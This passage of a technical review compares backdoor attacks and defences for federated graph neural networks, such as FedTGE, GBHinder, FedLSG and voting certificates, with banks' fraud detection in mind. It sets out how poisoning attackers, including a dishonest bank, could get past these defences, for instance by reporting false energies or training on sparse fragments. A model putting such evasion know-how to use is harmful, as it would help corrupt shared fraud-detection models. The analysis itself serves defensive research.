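The combined score $S$ can be misleading. On a dataset with two equally large classes, a useless model that always gives the target label has $A = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, so it scores 0.5. An attack that succeeds 53% of the time on a model with 90% accuracy also scores 0.5. High scores are easier to interpret. $S$ can't be higher than $A$, and if it is above 0.37, it can't be higher than $C$ either. A score of 0.82 means that the attack succeeded at least 82% of the time and that the model was at least 82% accurate.

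The table gives the scores of three backdoor attacks under FoolsGold and Krum. Bulyan's scores were within 0.02 of Krum's in every case.

| Dataset | Random triggers, FoolsGold | Random triggers, Krum | Opt-GDBA, FoolsGold | Opt-GDBA, Krum | GTA, FoolsGold | GTA, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (DD) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Anti-cancer compounds (NCI109) | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
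| Mutagenic molecules | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Toxic molecules (FRANKENSTEIN) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Ethereum accounts | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Fake news (Gossipcop) | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The defences failed most clearly against GTA on the Ethereum accounts, the data most like a bank's. The attack succeeded at least 82% of the time under FoolsGold and at least 75% of the time under Krum and Bulyan, and the model remained usable. Without a defence, GTA succeeded 78% of the time with the same share of malicious clients and half as many poisoned graphs. GTA isn't designed to keep its updates close to the honest ones, so the updates from ordinary training on poisoned data seem to have been inconspicuous enough to get past the defences.

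On the fake-news data, Krum and Bulyan cut the scores of all three attacks to between 0.00 and 0.02, which is suspiciously low. A score of 0.00 means that the model almost never gave a triggered graph the target label, even by mistake, yet the undefended model misclassified nearly a fifth of clean graphs.

NI-GDBA provides a check because it poisons nothing and instead searches for weaknesses in the finished model. On this dataset, it succeeded 100% of the time in every test without a defence, but scored 0.50 under Krum and Bulyan. If it still succeeded every time, the model's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Krum and Bulyan may have produced a model that labelled nearly everything as the other class, which would stop the backdoors but also make the model useless.

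Krum could easily have this effect when clients have little data, because it builds each round's model from a single client's update. Each of the 40 clients had only about 110 fake-news graphs. Bulyan combines many updates and shouldn't have the same problem, yet 27 of its 30 scores are identical to Krum's, including those for NI-GDBA and FedShift. This is odd for two such different rules and may be due to an implementation error.

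On the Ethereum data, Krum and Bulyan also seem to have helped two weak attacks, random triggers and Opt-GDBA, which scored 0.04 and 0.06 under FoolsGold but 0.42 and 0.44 under Krum. The server may have picked malicious updates in some rounds or runs, or the resulting model may have made more mistakes in the attacker's favour. The combined score is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

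Krum's most promising result is against GTA on FRANKENSTEIN, where the score was 0.29. If clean accuracy stayed around 60%, this corresponds to an attack success rate of about 35%, no more than the model's ordinary mistakes would produce. GTA had succeeded 79% of the time without a defence and with less poisoning, so Krum may have removed the backdoor. However, the model was barely better than guessing even before the attack.

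### When the server can't see the updates

All these rules need information about individual updates, which can reveal details of a client's data. Some federations therefore use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

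Suppose three banks have updates of 0.6, 0.9 and 7.0, and the third is malicious. The first and second banks share the number 5, the first and third share −2, and the second and third share 4. The bank named first in each pair adds their shared number to its update.

| Bank | Update | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 + 5 − 2 = 3.6 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.9 − 5 + 4 = −0.1 |
| Third | 7.0 | 7.0 + 2 − 4 = 5.0 |

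The secret numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct sum of 8.5. But it can't tell that one bank sent 7.0, because the values it receives look random. For the same reason, it can't sort the updates for a median, measure the distances between them for Krum, or compare their directions for FoolsGold.

Clipping can still work if clients prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, as Fenaux and colleagues describe. RLR could in principle work too, because it needs only the sums of the clients' updates and votes. The clients would have to prove that each vote is +1 or −1 and matches the update, since otherwise one attacker could submit a vote that counts as a thousand.

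The server could see every update in the tests described above, so secure aggregation doesn't explain those failures. Chen and colleagues state this access as an assumption of their defence. Secure aggregation is still a realistic obstacle for graph models. Xu and colleagues mention a federated graph model that predicts the paths of moving objects and uses secure aggregation to prevent information leaks. Competing banks would have a similar reason to hide their updates from the server, but would then have to give up most of the rules that might catch a dishonest member.

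## Do defences built for graph models do better?

Several teams have designed defences specifically for federated graph models. FedTGE, from *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning* (Wan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), filters out suspicious clients. *MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cleans the global model at the server. GBHinder, from *Fend for Yourself!* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), lets each honest client correct the model it downloads. FedLSG, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to assess edges and clients.

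In their designers' own tests, all four graph defences usually beat general rules such as FoolsGold, and three often cut attack success from over 80% to below 10%. It is less clear that they would protect a group of banks, because each relies on something a real federation may not have, and only two of the teams tested an attacker who knows the defence.

| Defence | Runs on | Relies on | Attacker who knows the defence |
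|---|---|---|---|
| FedTGE | Clients and server | Truthful reports from all clients | Not tested |
| MultiKD | Server | Clean, labelled graphs at the server | Not tested |
| GBHinder | Honest clients | Each honest client's own data and past model | Tested |
| FedLSG | Clients and server | Attacked clients running the defence too | Tested |

### FedTGE: how typical does each node look?

FedTGE is for node classification. It takes the model's raw scores for an account, one per class, and turns them into a single number called the account's energy:

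$$E(v) = -\log \sum_y \exp\big(f_y(v)\big)$$

Here $f_y(v)$ is the model's raw score for giving account $v$ the label $y$. An account that scores 5 for "legitimate" and 1 for "fraudulent" has an energy of about −5.0, while one that scores 1 and 0.5 has an energy of about −1.5. Low energy means the account looks typical to the model. Each round then works as follows.

1. Each client trains as usual. It then makes disturbed copies of its nodes by changing their features and randomly adding or removing edges, and trains a little longer so that real nodes get low energy and disturbed copies get high energy.
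2. Each client sends the server its model and the energies of its nodes.
3. The server sorts the clients into clusters with similar energies and drops the cluster whose average energy is highest.
4. It links any two remaining clients whose energies have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and moves the energies of linked clients closer together. It also drops any client without links.
5. It averages the remaining models, giving more weight to clients with low energy and many links.

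The method assumes that a trigger looks somewhat like a random disturbance, so a poisoned client should report unusual and rather high energies.

Wan and colleagues tested FedTGE on five citation, co-author and product networks, with random triggers of up to four nodes. The table shows the attack success rates on non-IID data.

| Dataset | No defence, 30% malicious | FedTGE, 10% malicious | FedTGE, 30% | FedTGE, 50% |
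|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75% | 26% | 44% | 42% |
| PubMed | 94% | 4% | 33% | 25% |
| Computer science co-authors | 60% | 23% | 28% | 22% |
| Physics co-authors | 60% | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Amazon photo products | 33% | 20% | 5% | 6% |

FedTGE clearly weakened the attacks with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but in most of these tests the backdoor still worked at least a fifth of the time. On Cora with 30% malicious clients, a defence called FLTrust left a slightly lower attack success rate (42%) and a more accurate model than FedTGE did, although it needs a small clean dataset at the server.

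FedTGE didn't reliably do better against fewer attackers. On IID data with 10% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on PubMed and 60% on the computer science network, more often than with 50% malicious. Like FedGraph, FedTGE may therefore be weaker against a lone dishonest bank than against several.

Most of the protection comes from dropping clients. On PubMed, clustering alone achieved almost the same result as the full method, while with reweighting alone the attack still succeeded about 81% of the time. Switching the clustering algorithm to DBSCAN, a common alternative, raised the attack's success rate on PubMed from 33% to 75%.

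FedTGE's main weakness is that clients calculate their own energies. The server doesn't have the nodes, so it can't check the numbers, and a dishonest bank could report false ones. FedTGE is therefore better suited to stopping an attacker who has poisoned a bank's data than one who controls the bank's software. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that FedTGE can't remove a backdoor that is already in the model.

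### MultiKD: retraining the global model

MultiKD uses knowledge distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate others (the teachers). The server averages the clients' models as usual, and the result is the student. The teachers are the clients' separate models, including those from malicious clients, which MultiKD doesn't try to identify.

The server feeds a few clean graphs through all of these models and compares how strongly each node activates them. If $H^l_{ij}$ is the $j$th number in node $i$'s representation at layer $l$, the node's "attention" at that layer is

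$$A^l_i = \sum_j \left|H^l_{ij}\right|^2$$

After rescaling these values, the server trains the student to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ is the student's error on the true labels.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ is the average difference between the student's attention and each teacher's.
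- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}$ compares how similar the attention is between every pair of layers, in the student and in each teacher.

The student then becomes the new global model. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a malicious teacher is useful here, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean graphs.

MultiKD was tested on graph classification with ten clients, five of them chosen at random in each round. Malicious clients poisoned half of their graphs, with triggers about 30% as large as an average graph. The four datasets contained proteins (PROTEINS and DD) and molecules (NCI1 and AIDS). Without a defence, the four attacks succeeded between 24% and 99% of the time. With MultiKD, none succeeded more than 8.6% of the time. UGBA's success rate on DD, for example, fell from 98.9% to 8.0%.

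Clean accuracy was often higher with a defence than without one, and the largest drop was under 4 percentage points. When the clients' data were non-IID, the drop reached about 6 points for one attack, and the model was right only 59–63% of the time.

Some success rates are surprisingly low. Under Opt-GDBA, the defended model was only 69% accurate on NCI1, which has two classes, yet the attack succeeded just 0.11% of the time. Ordinary mistakes alone could produce a success rate of about 30%. Either nearly all of the mistakes were predictions of the non-target class, or the researchers counted successes differently. The results on AIDS are easier to trust because the models were at least 95% accurate. MultiKD kept the success rate of every attack on that dataset below 4%.

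It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the teachers. Dropping the attention term raised the success rates of Opt-GDBA-like attacks to 14–18% on three datasets, and dropping the relation term raised them to 26–43%. But the comparison did not include a version that drops both terms and trains only on the clean graphs, which would be the simplest alternative for a server that has such data.

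The server needs very little clean data. Zhang and colleagues gave it 5% of the test set, which by my calculation is about 11 graphs for PROTEINS and 41 for NCI1. But the server must be able to trust the labels on that data, and the graphs must resemble the clients' own. In a federation of competing banks, an honest bank would have to give the server data on real customers. The server must also have access to every client's model.

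### Why removing the attacker isn't enough

FedTGE can only keep malicious updates out, not undo the effects of any that get through. Zhu and colleagues tested whether such effects last, using three kinds of backdoor attack. The attackers took part for 10 rounds and then left, and the backdoors persisted through another 200 rounds of training without them.

Like Sun, Li and colleagues, they attribute this to honest clients having no triggered graphs. They add that each client has only part of the data, which may be too little to overwrite the backdoor by accident. For banks, this means expelling a dishonest member would not by itself repair the model.

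The team has published its code, so others can check this result. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) again claim in the *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* that about 10 rounds of attack are enough. However, the example settings in the appendix start the attack after 500 clean rounds, continue it for 100 rounds and then train for 400 more. A replication that uses these settings would test a much longer attack than the one claimed.

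### GBHinder: comparing the model with its own past

GBHinder runs entirely on honest clients, and the server only has to average the model updates. Each client keeps the model it produced the last time it took part and uses it as a reference, called the anchor. A client taking part for the first time trains an anchor on its own data.

When the client downloads the global model, it trains it on its own graphs with two extra terms:

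$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification error. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ compares attention in the new model with attention in the anchor, using a version of MultiKD's measure that gives more weight to well-connected nodes. It compares each layer of the anchor with the next layer of the new model, because Zhu and colleagues expect a trigger's effect to grow from layer to layer and want to stop it before it does. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}$ penalises large differences between the representations of neighbouring nodes.

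An anchor that never changed would become outdated, so the client also updates it after each pass through its data:

$$h \leftarrow a\,h + (1-a)\,w, \qquad a = a_0\left(1 - e^{-\gamma\delta}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the anchor and $w$ is the model the client is training. To compute $\delta$, the client randomly adds and removes edges in some graphs, then measures how far $w$'s output for the altered graphs is from $h$'s output for the originals. A large $\delta$ suggests that $w$ is unstable and may contain a backdoor.

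The team sets $a_0 = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 10$. If $\delta = 0.01$, then $a$ is about 0.09 and the new model almost replaces the anchor. If $\delta = 0.5$, then $a$ is about 0.89 and the anchor changes slowly. But the client makes ten passes per round, so even at $a = 0.9$ the original anchor makes up only about 35% of the final one. The client starts its next round from its latest local model, so the anchor stays clean only if the cleaning works in every round.

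The main tests used the same four datasets as MultiKD, with ten clients, including two malicious ones that poisoned half of their graphs with three-node triggers. Across four attacks, the success rate was 25–93% without a defence and 2–10% with GBHinder. Clean accuracy was at most 3 percentage points below that of an unattacked model. The success rate also depended on which layers were aligned. Under Opt-GDBA on NCI1, aligning each layer with the next one left a success rate of 6.5%, while aligning matching layers left 17.4%.

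One of the four attacks, NI-GDBA, doesn't plant a backdoor. GBHinder still cut its success rate from 85–88% to 8–10%, so the defence must do something other than remove backdoors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on disturbed graphs makes the model generally more stable. Some of GBHinder's protection against real backdoors may also come from this stability. The caution about low success rates on two-class datasets applies here too, since the defended models were only 70–81% accurate on three of the four datasets.

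GBHinder did worse as the share of malicious clients rose towards 50%, because the server still averages in every malicious update. But the honest clients' own copies still resisted the trigger just before averaging. An honest bank could therefore use its own cleaned copy instead of the global model, though it would lose the latest contributions from other banks.

The method needs no clean data at the server and is compatible with secure aggregation. Its main drawbacks are that it takes more computing time and each client must store an extra model. On NCI1, client training took 3.8 seconds instead of 0.5.

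### FedLSG: asking a language model

FedLSG is for node classification, and it acts on both edges and clients.

1. Each client gives every edge a suspicion score by fixed rules. An edge scores higher if, for example, it joins dissimilar nodes, crosses between communities or joins nodes with few neighbours in common.
2. The client takes the most suspicious edges, up to 256, and describes them in short sentences, such as "This connection crosses community boundaries."
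3. A small language-model component on the client, trained to imitate a full language model at the server, gives each of these edges a second score.
4. The client combines the two scores into a risk $\tilde r_{uv}$ and reduces the edge's influence in the GNN from $s_{uv}$ to $s_{uv}(1-\kappa_e \tilde r_{uv})$, where $\kappa_e$ sets the strength of the reduction. It doesn't delete the edge.
5. The language model at the server also reads a summary of each client's behaviour. Combined with another set of rules, this gives the client a trust score $\tau_i$, which determines its weight in the average:

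$$w_i = 1 - \kappa_a(1-\tau_i)\,\omega_t$$

Here $\kappa_a$ limits how much weight a client can lose, and $\omega_t$ can vary by round.

The next table gives the success rates of DPGBA and UGBA from the same tests as the RLR results, with 12 of the 20 clients attacked. RIGBD, a defence for non-federated graph models, drops edges at random during training.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | FedTGE | RIGBD | FedLSG |
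|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, Citeseer | 92.4% | 35.5% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 93.5% | 21.2% | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 87.2% | 28.3% | 26.3% | 4.5% |
| DPGBA, Ogb-arxiv | 95.4% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 30.2% |
| UGBA, Citeseer | 99.7% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| UGBA, PubMed | 94.2% | 77.4% | 59.4% | 32.3% |
| UGBA, Flickr | 83.3% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA, Ogb-arxiv | 99.5% | 72.1% | 7.6% | 0.4% |

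With FedLSG, attacks had the lowest success rate in every row (tied with RIGBD in one), and the model lost almost no clean accuracy. UGBA still succeeded about a third of the time on PubMed. Zhou and colleagues give 42.3% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test, so the true figure may be higher.

RIGBD beat FedTGE in all eight rows, although it wasn't designed for federated learning. This suggests that weakening suspicious edges inside each client's graph can help more than choosing between clients. However, RIGBD lowered accuracy more, by up to about 5 percentage points.

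The language model may contribute little to the defence. Zhou and colleagues deliberately keep its influence small, and they list the influence of trust on the average as 0.08. If this is $\kappa_a$, a client the server completely distrusts keeps 92% of its weight. Even if the server identified all 12 attacked clients perfectly, their combined share would fall only from 60% to 58%. The size of the language model also made little difference. On PubMed, DPGBA still succeeded 8.2% of the time against the defence with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 7.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

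However, Zhou and colleagues report that success rates rose substantially when they removed the client's language-model component. That version seems to have lacked the client's whole trust estimate, which may include the rule-based scores. Testing a version with only the rule-based scores would show what the language model adds.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of attacked clients from 10 to all 50, and attack success rates stayed low throughout. When every client is attacked, the server has no honest updates to favour, so the protection must come from the reduced edge weights, either while the attacked clients train or later when someone uses the model.

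This is reasonable under the paper's threat model, in which the attacker can alter a client's data but not its training. That model covers a fraud ring that feeds false records to an honest bank, but not a dishonest bank, which could switch the defence off.

FedLSG also needs a trusted server that can run a language model, and clients send that server more information than they would in ordinary federated learning. The extra information includes summaries of how varied a client's labels are and how its graph is connected. If the client is a bank, the variety of its labels could hint at how much fraud it has.

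### How FedTGE did in other hands

Each team ranks its own method first overall, so re-tests by others are valuable. Of these four defences, only FedTGE has been re-tested by others. Besides the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues tested it on node classification with 20% of clients malicious.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | FLAME | FedTGE | GBHinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random triggers, Citeseer | 94.1% | 33.5% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
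| Random triggers, PubMed | 74.9% | 41.5% | 22.3% | 13.7% |
| Random triggers, Amazon photo | 95.3% | 31.1% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| UGBA, Citeseer | 86.7% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| UGBA, PubMed | 87.5% | 1.9% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| UGBA, Amazon photo | 95.4% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

In this re-test, random triggers on PubMed succeeded 22% of the time, which is between the 4% and 33% that Wan and colleagues found with 10% and 30% malicious clients. Their results therefore seem to hold up in this setting. UGBA's success rates against FedTGE on Citeseer are also similar in the two re-tests, at 18% with a fifth of clients malicious and 20% with three fifths. On PubMed, though, UGBA succeeded 33% of the time with a fifth of clients malicious and 77% with three fifths. Wan and colleagues' tests and this re-test used at most 50% malicious clients, so the 77% may be more relevant to an attacker majority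 than to a bank with one dishonest partner.

The two graph-specific defences, FedTGE and GBHinder, didn't always do best. FLAME, which is for federated learning in general, did better than both against UGBA on PubMed, with a clean accuracy of 84%. But FLAME was unreliable. On the computer science co-author network, UGBA succeeded 85.5% of the time against FLAME, compared with 8.2% against FedTGE and 6.3% against GBHinder.

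FedTGE did much worse on graph classification. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, attack success rates under FedTGE ranged from 6% to 87%, with the worst results against NI-GDBA. These tests are hard for FedTGE because Wan and colleagues designed it for node classification, and because NI-GDBA sends no malicious updates to detect.

MultiKD also re-tested FedTGE on whole graphs, with similarly uneven results, but this isn't independent confirmation, since MultiKD and GBHinder share three authors. The two papers also report the same attack success rates against FedTGE (72.91% on PROTEINS and 81.22% on DD) and the same clean accuracies, even though one tested UGBA, the other tested NI-GDBA, and their default GNNs differ. This may be a copying error, but at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

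Neither paper compares MultiKD with GBHinder directly. Their tests share datasets and several attacks but use different GNNs and trigger sizes, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the two defences.

Computing time also affects the comparison. Zhu and colleagues timed FedTGE and GBHinder on graph classification with GTA triggers and 30% of clients malicious. GBHinder can save time by running its extra calculations on only a sample of the edges and data.

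| Defence | NCI1, client time | NCI1, attack success | PROTEINS, client time | PROTEINS, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 s | 92.7% | 0.1 s | 90.6% |
| FedTGE | 2.1 s | 19.0% | 1.0 s | 30.2% |
| GBHinder, 25% sample | 2.3 s | 17.6% | 1.1 s | 9.3% |
| GBHinder, 50% sample | 3.8 s | 12.4% | 2.7 s | 11.4% |

At about the same cost, the two defences were nearly level on NCI1, while GBHinder was clearly ahead on PROTEINS.

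### Attackers who know the defence

Fixed attacks tend to make a new defence look better than it is, because they weren't designed to get past it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Zhu and colleagues built one by adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ to the attacker's objective in UGBA, which is already designed to keep neighbouring nodes similar and so partly satisfies $\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}$.

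| Dataset | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, GBHinder |
|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 69.1% | 12.3% |
| PROTEINS | 44.6% | 6.7% |
| DD | 68.4% | 18.6% |
| AIDS | 38.5% | 3.6% |

The extra requirement seems to have weakened the attack even without a defence. On DD, the attack still succeeded against GBHinder more than twice as often as any of the four attacks in the main tests. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one way of adapting. An attacker could also try to corrupt the anchors slowly over many rounds, which this experiment doesn't test.

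Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker even more knowledge. The attacker knew FedLSG's language model, GNN and method of combining scores, and optimised DPGBA and UGBA triggers against the whole system. They describe the increase in attack success as slight. FedLSG still did better against this attacker than most other defences did against ordinary attacks.

That knowledge goes well beyond gray-box access, but the attack may have been weaker than it sounds. It relied on gradients, and FedLSG turns some of its measurements into words such as "low" or "high" before passing them to the language model. A small change to a trigger usually doesn't change those words, so an attacker gets no useful gradient through that step without some approximation.

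A dishonest bank could also simply leave the defence out of its own training. GBHinder's tests allow for this, since Zhu and colleagues assume that malicious clients don't follow the protocol. An equivalent test of FedLSG would let attacked clients train without reducing any edge weights, and a test of FedTGE would let them report false energies. Until someone runs those tests, the results for FedLSG and FedTGE apply mainly to clients that have poisoned data but still follow the protocol.

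## What can be proved about a backdoored graph model?

A certificate is a proof that no trigger up to a certain size can change a model's prediction for a given input. It covers every attack within that limit, whereas a test of a defence covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Yang and colleagues, who designed Opt-GDBA, also developed a certified defence for federated graph classification. It changes only how a bank uses the finished model, so it applies whether or not the model contains a backdoor.

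### Voting on pieces of a graph

To classify a customer, the bank splits the customer's transaction graph into $T$ subgraphs (30 by default), and the model votes on each.

1. The bank applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any text into a random-looking number, to the identifier of every account and to the pair of identifiers of every payment. The resulting number puts each account and each payment into one of $T$ groups.
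2. Subgraph $t$ contains all the accounts, but only the payments in group $t$ and the features of the accounts in group $t$. All other features become zero.
3. The model labels each subgraph. The label with the most votes wins, and in a tie the label with the lower number wins.

Each payment appears in only one subgraph, and so do each account's features. An attacker who adds or deletes one payment, or rewrites one account's features, therefore changes at most one subgraph and at most one vote. The size $m$ of a trigger is the total number of these additions, deletions and rewrites.

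Suppose label $y$ has $T_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $T_z$. In the worst case, every change moves a vote from $y$ to $z$, so $y$ is sure to win if

$$T_y - m > T_z + m$$

If $y$ has the lower number, it also wins when the two sides are equal. The largest trigger that can't change the result is therefore

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z - 1 + \mathbb{1}(y<z)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}(y<z)$ is 1 if $y$ has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

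Suppose 20 subgraphs vote "fraudulent" and 10 vote "legitimate". A money launderer who makes four changes can at best reduce the lead to 16–14, so the customer still fails the check. Five changes could produce a 15–15 tie, and six could reverse the result.

The bank never sees the graph from before the launderer added the trigger, but it can apply the same reasoning to the graph it receives. If that graph gets 20 votes for "legitimate" and 10 for "fraudulent", every graph within four changes of it is also classified as "legitimate". If the trigger made at most four changes, the original graph is one of these, so the trigger can't be the reason that this customer passed.

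Yang and colleagues also prove that the limit is tight, meaning that no one can prove a larger one from the vote counts alone. For any trigger size above $m^*$, some model would produce the same votes on the clean graph but change its prediction when the trigger is added. A particular model may still withstand larger triggers, partly because several changes can fall in the same subgraph. A launderer who made 20 changes without regard to the hash would affect only about 15 of 30 subgraphs on average.

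The proof doesn't depend on why a change would fool the model. It therefore also covers attacks such as NI-GDBA, which look for weaknesses in an unpoisoned model, as long as they make few enough changes.

### How much accuracy remains

Certified accuracy at size $m$ is the share of clean test graphs that the vote labels correctly and whose label no trigger of size $m$ could change. At size 20, Yang and colleagues found it close to the model's normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. These results must come from larger values of $T$ than the default, because even a 30–0 vote withstands at most 15 changes, and certifying size 20 requires at least 40 subgraphs.

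The most relevant of the six datasets consists of Bitcoin transactions labelled licit or illicit. The model's normal accuracy on it was 73%. With 30 subgraphs, certified accuracy was 44% for triggers of 13 changes, the largest size for which any graph had a certificate. With 50 subgraphs, certified accuracy at that size was 58%, and the largest size with any certificate was 23 changes.

These numbers are weaker than they look. The Bitcoin test set has equal numbers of licit and illicit graphs, so a model that gave every graph the same label would have a certified accuracy of about 50% at size 13. The average graph has about 15 nodes and 14 edges. If the bank splits it into 30 subgraphs, about 11 of them will have no edges and no features. These subgraphs are indistinguishable to the model, so it gives them all the same label and their votes are identical.

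Splitting a graph also destroys its overall structure, and small graphs have little structure to begin with. Yang and colleagues tried to compensate by letting honest clients fine-tune the model on subgraphs of their own training graphs. The table shows how much of the average graph is left in each subgraph and whether the fine-tuning helped.

| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Edges per graph | Edges per subgraph ($T = 30$) | Certified accuracy after fine-tuning |
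|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin transactions | 73% | 14 | 0.5 | Higher |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 74% | 20 | 0.7 | Higher |
| Proteins (PROTEINS) | 73% | 70 | 2.3 | Higher |
| Proteins (DD) | 73% | 519 | 17 | Lower |
| Collaborations (COLLAB) | 75% | 2,337 | 78 | Lower |
| Online discussions (RDT-M5K) | 53% | 228 | 8 | Lower |

Before fine-tuning, certified accuracy was far below normal accuracy on MUTAG and PROTEINS because the model labelled too few of their subgraphs correctly. On the three datasets with larger graphs, fine-tuning made the results worse, possibly because the model couldn't learn to recognise both the whole graphs and their much sparser subgraphs.

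### What a backdoor accuracy of zero means

Yang and colleagues report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of 0 on all six datasets, regardless of the number of subgraphs, the share of malicious clients or the trigger size. On test graphs that Opt-GDBA had caused the undefended model to misclassify, the vote never gave the target label and gave the correct label 92–100% of the time. A four-node trigger has at most six edges, and these are usually split among several subgraphs, so the model rarely receives the whole trigger at once.

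Despite its name, this score guarantees nothing about other triggers. The theorem behind it only states when the target label wins the vote on one particular triggered graph, and the bank can find that out by counting the votes. On the four two-class datasets, a vote that always went against the target label would also score 0 and label all of these graphs correctly. The results on the other two datasets, which have three and five classes, are better evidence, because a vote that always gave the same answer could hardly have been right 96% and 92% of the time.

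Opt-GDBA also trains its backdoor on whole graphs, so it wasn't designed to beat this defence. A malicious bank that expected the vote could train on sparse fragments labelled "legitimate". If the model then classified enough fragments of a launderer's clean graph as "legitimate", the launderer would pass without any trigger. The certificate would still be valid even though the answer was wrong, because it guarantees only that a trigger can't change the answer.

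The defence does not change the poisoned model, so any bank that runs the model on whole graphs remains exposed. A bank that uses the vote has to make 30 or more predictions per customer.

### Payments, features and new accounts

A trigger's size can exceed the number of edges it adds. If an account's features include its number of payments, a single new payment changes one edge and the features of two accounts, which can affect three subgraphs. A trigger of six payments among four accounts would have a size of 10 (six edges and four accounts' features), which is more than a 20–10 vote can withstand.

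New accounts are a more serious problem. Every subgraph contains all the accounts, so a new account appears in all 30, even if it has neither payments nor features in most of them. A readout that pools all nodes may give a slightly different result for every subgraph, and one new account could in principle change every vote. Yang and colleagues measure the size of a change by counting changed edges and changed features, so the certificate doesn't cover added accounts. The hash also requires permanent account identifiers. If a bank numbered the accounts in each graph from 1, one new account could shift the numbers of the others and reshuffle the groups.

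Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, point out that GNNCert, a closely related voting defence, can't handle new nodes. Their node-centred version handles them by keeping each node's edges together. For graph classification, subgraph $i$ contains only the nodes in group $i$, the edges among them, and one artificial node connected to them all. A new account then affects only one vote, even if it makes a thousand payments. However, this loses even more structure, because an edge survives only if both ends are in the same group, which is true of about one edge in 30 when there are 30 groups.

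Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 60% for graph classification when an attacker can change 10 nodes or edges, and about 70% for node classification with 200 changes. For node classification, each subgraph keeps all nodes but only the outgoing edges of one group, so a node outside the group can't influence its neighbours in that subgraph. The argument seems to hold only if the attacker doesn't change the target node's own features, since those help determine its label in every subgraph.

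### Certificates for training

A voting certificate compares two versions of a test graph under one model, whereas a training certificate compares two models on the same test input, one trained with the poisoned data and one without. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented the first general framework for training certificates against backdoors in federated learning.

In each round, the server averages the updates as usual. It then scales down the whole model, rather than each update, if needed to keep the norm of its weights at most $\rho$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and labels each test input by majority vote among them. If the attack has changed the weights only slightly, the noise hides most of the difference, and the vote gives the same label as it would with copies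 of an unpoisoned model.

If $R$ identical attackers strike in a single round, the result is safe as long as the trigger changes each poisoned example by less than

$$\frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,s\,L}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2\prod_t\left(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

Here $p$ is each attacker's weight in the average, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the attacker scales up its update, $\tau$ is its number of local training steps, $\eta$ is their size and $s$ is the share of its data it poisons. $L$ measures how strongly changes in the data affect the gradient, and $C$ grows with the lead of the winning label. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the product runs over the rounds after the attack.

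Doubling the number of attackers halves the limit. In a larger federation, $p$ is smaller and the limit is higher, but an attacker can cancel this advantage by scaling up its update, as in model replacement.

The product represents how later honest rounds weaken the attack. With $\rho/\sigma = 2$, each factor is about 0.95, so 100 clean rounds would raise the limit about tenfold. But $\rho$ limits the length of the whole model, while the server adds noise to every weight. At that ratio, the noise in a model with 10,000 weights would be about 50 times as long as the model. With much less noise, each factor is almost exactly 1, and later rounds barely raise the limit. Xie and colleagues also found that extra rounds stopped raising the limit once $\rho/\sigma$ was large.

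CRFL would need much more theory before it could protect a graph model. Its proof requires a convex loss, which a multi-layer GNN doesn't have, and the experiments use only logistic regression, on loan records and handwritten characters. The analysis assumes that all attackers strike once, in the same round, although Xie and colleagues describe how to extend it to repeated attacks. The value of $L$ in their experiments also depends on poisoned examples keeping their original labels, but most of the graph attacks rely on false labels.

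Noise also costs accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* tested CRFL against a backdoor attack called F3BA.

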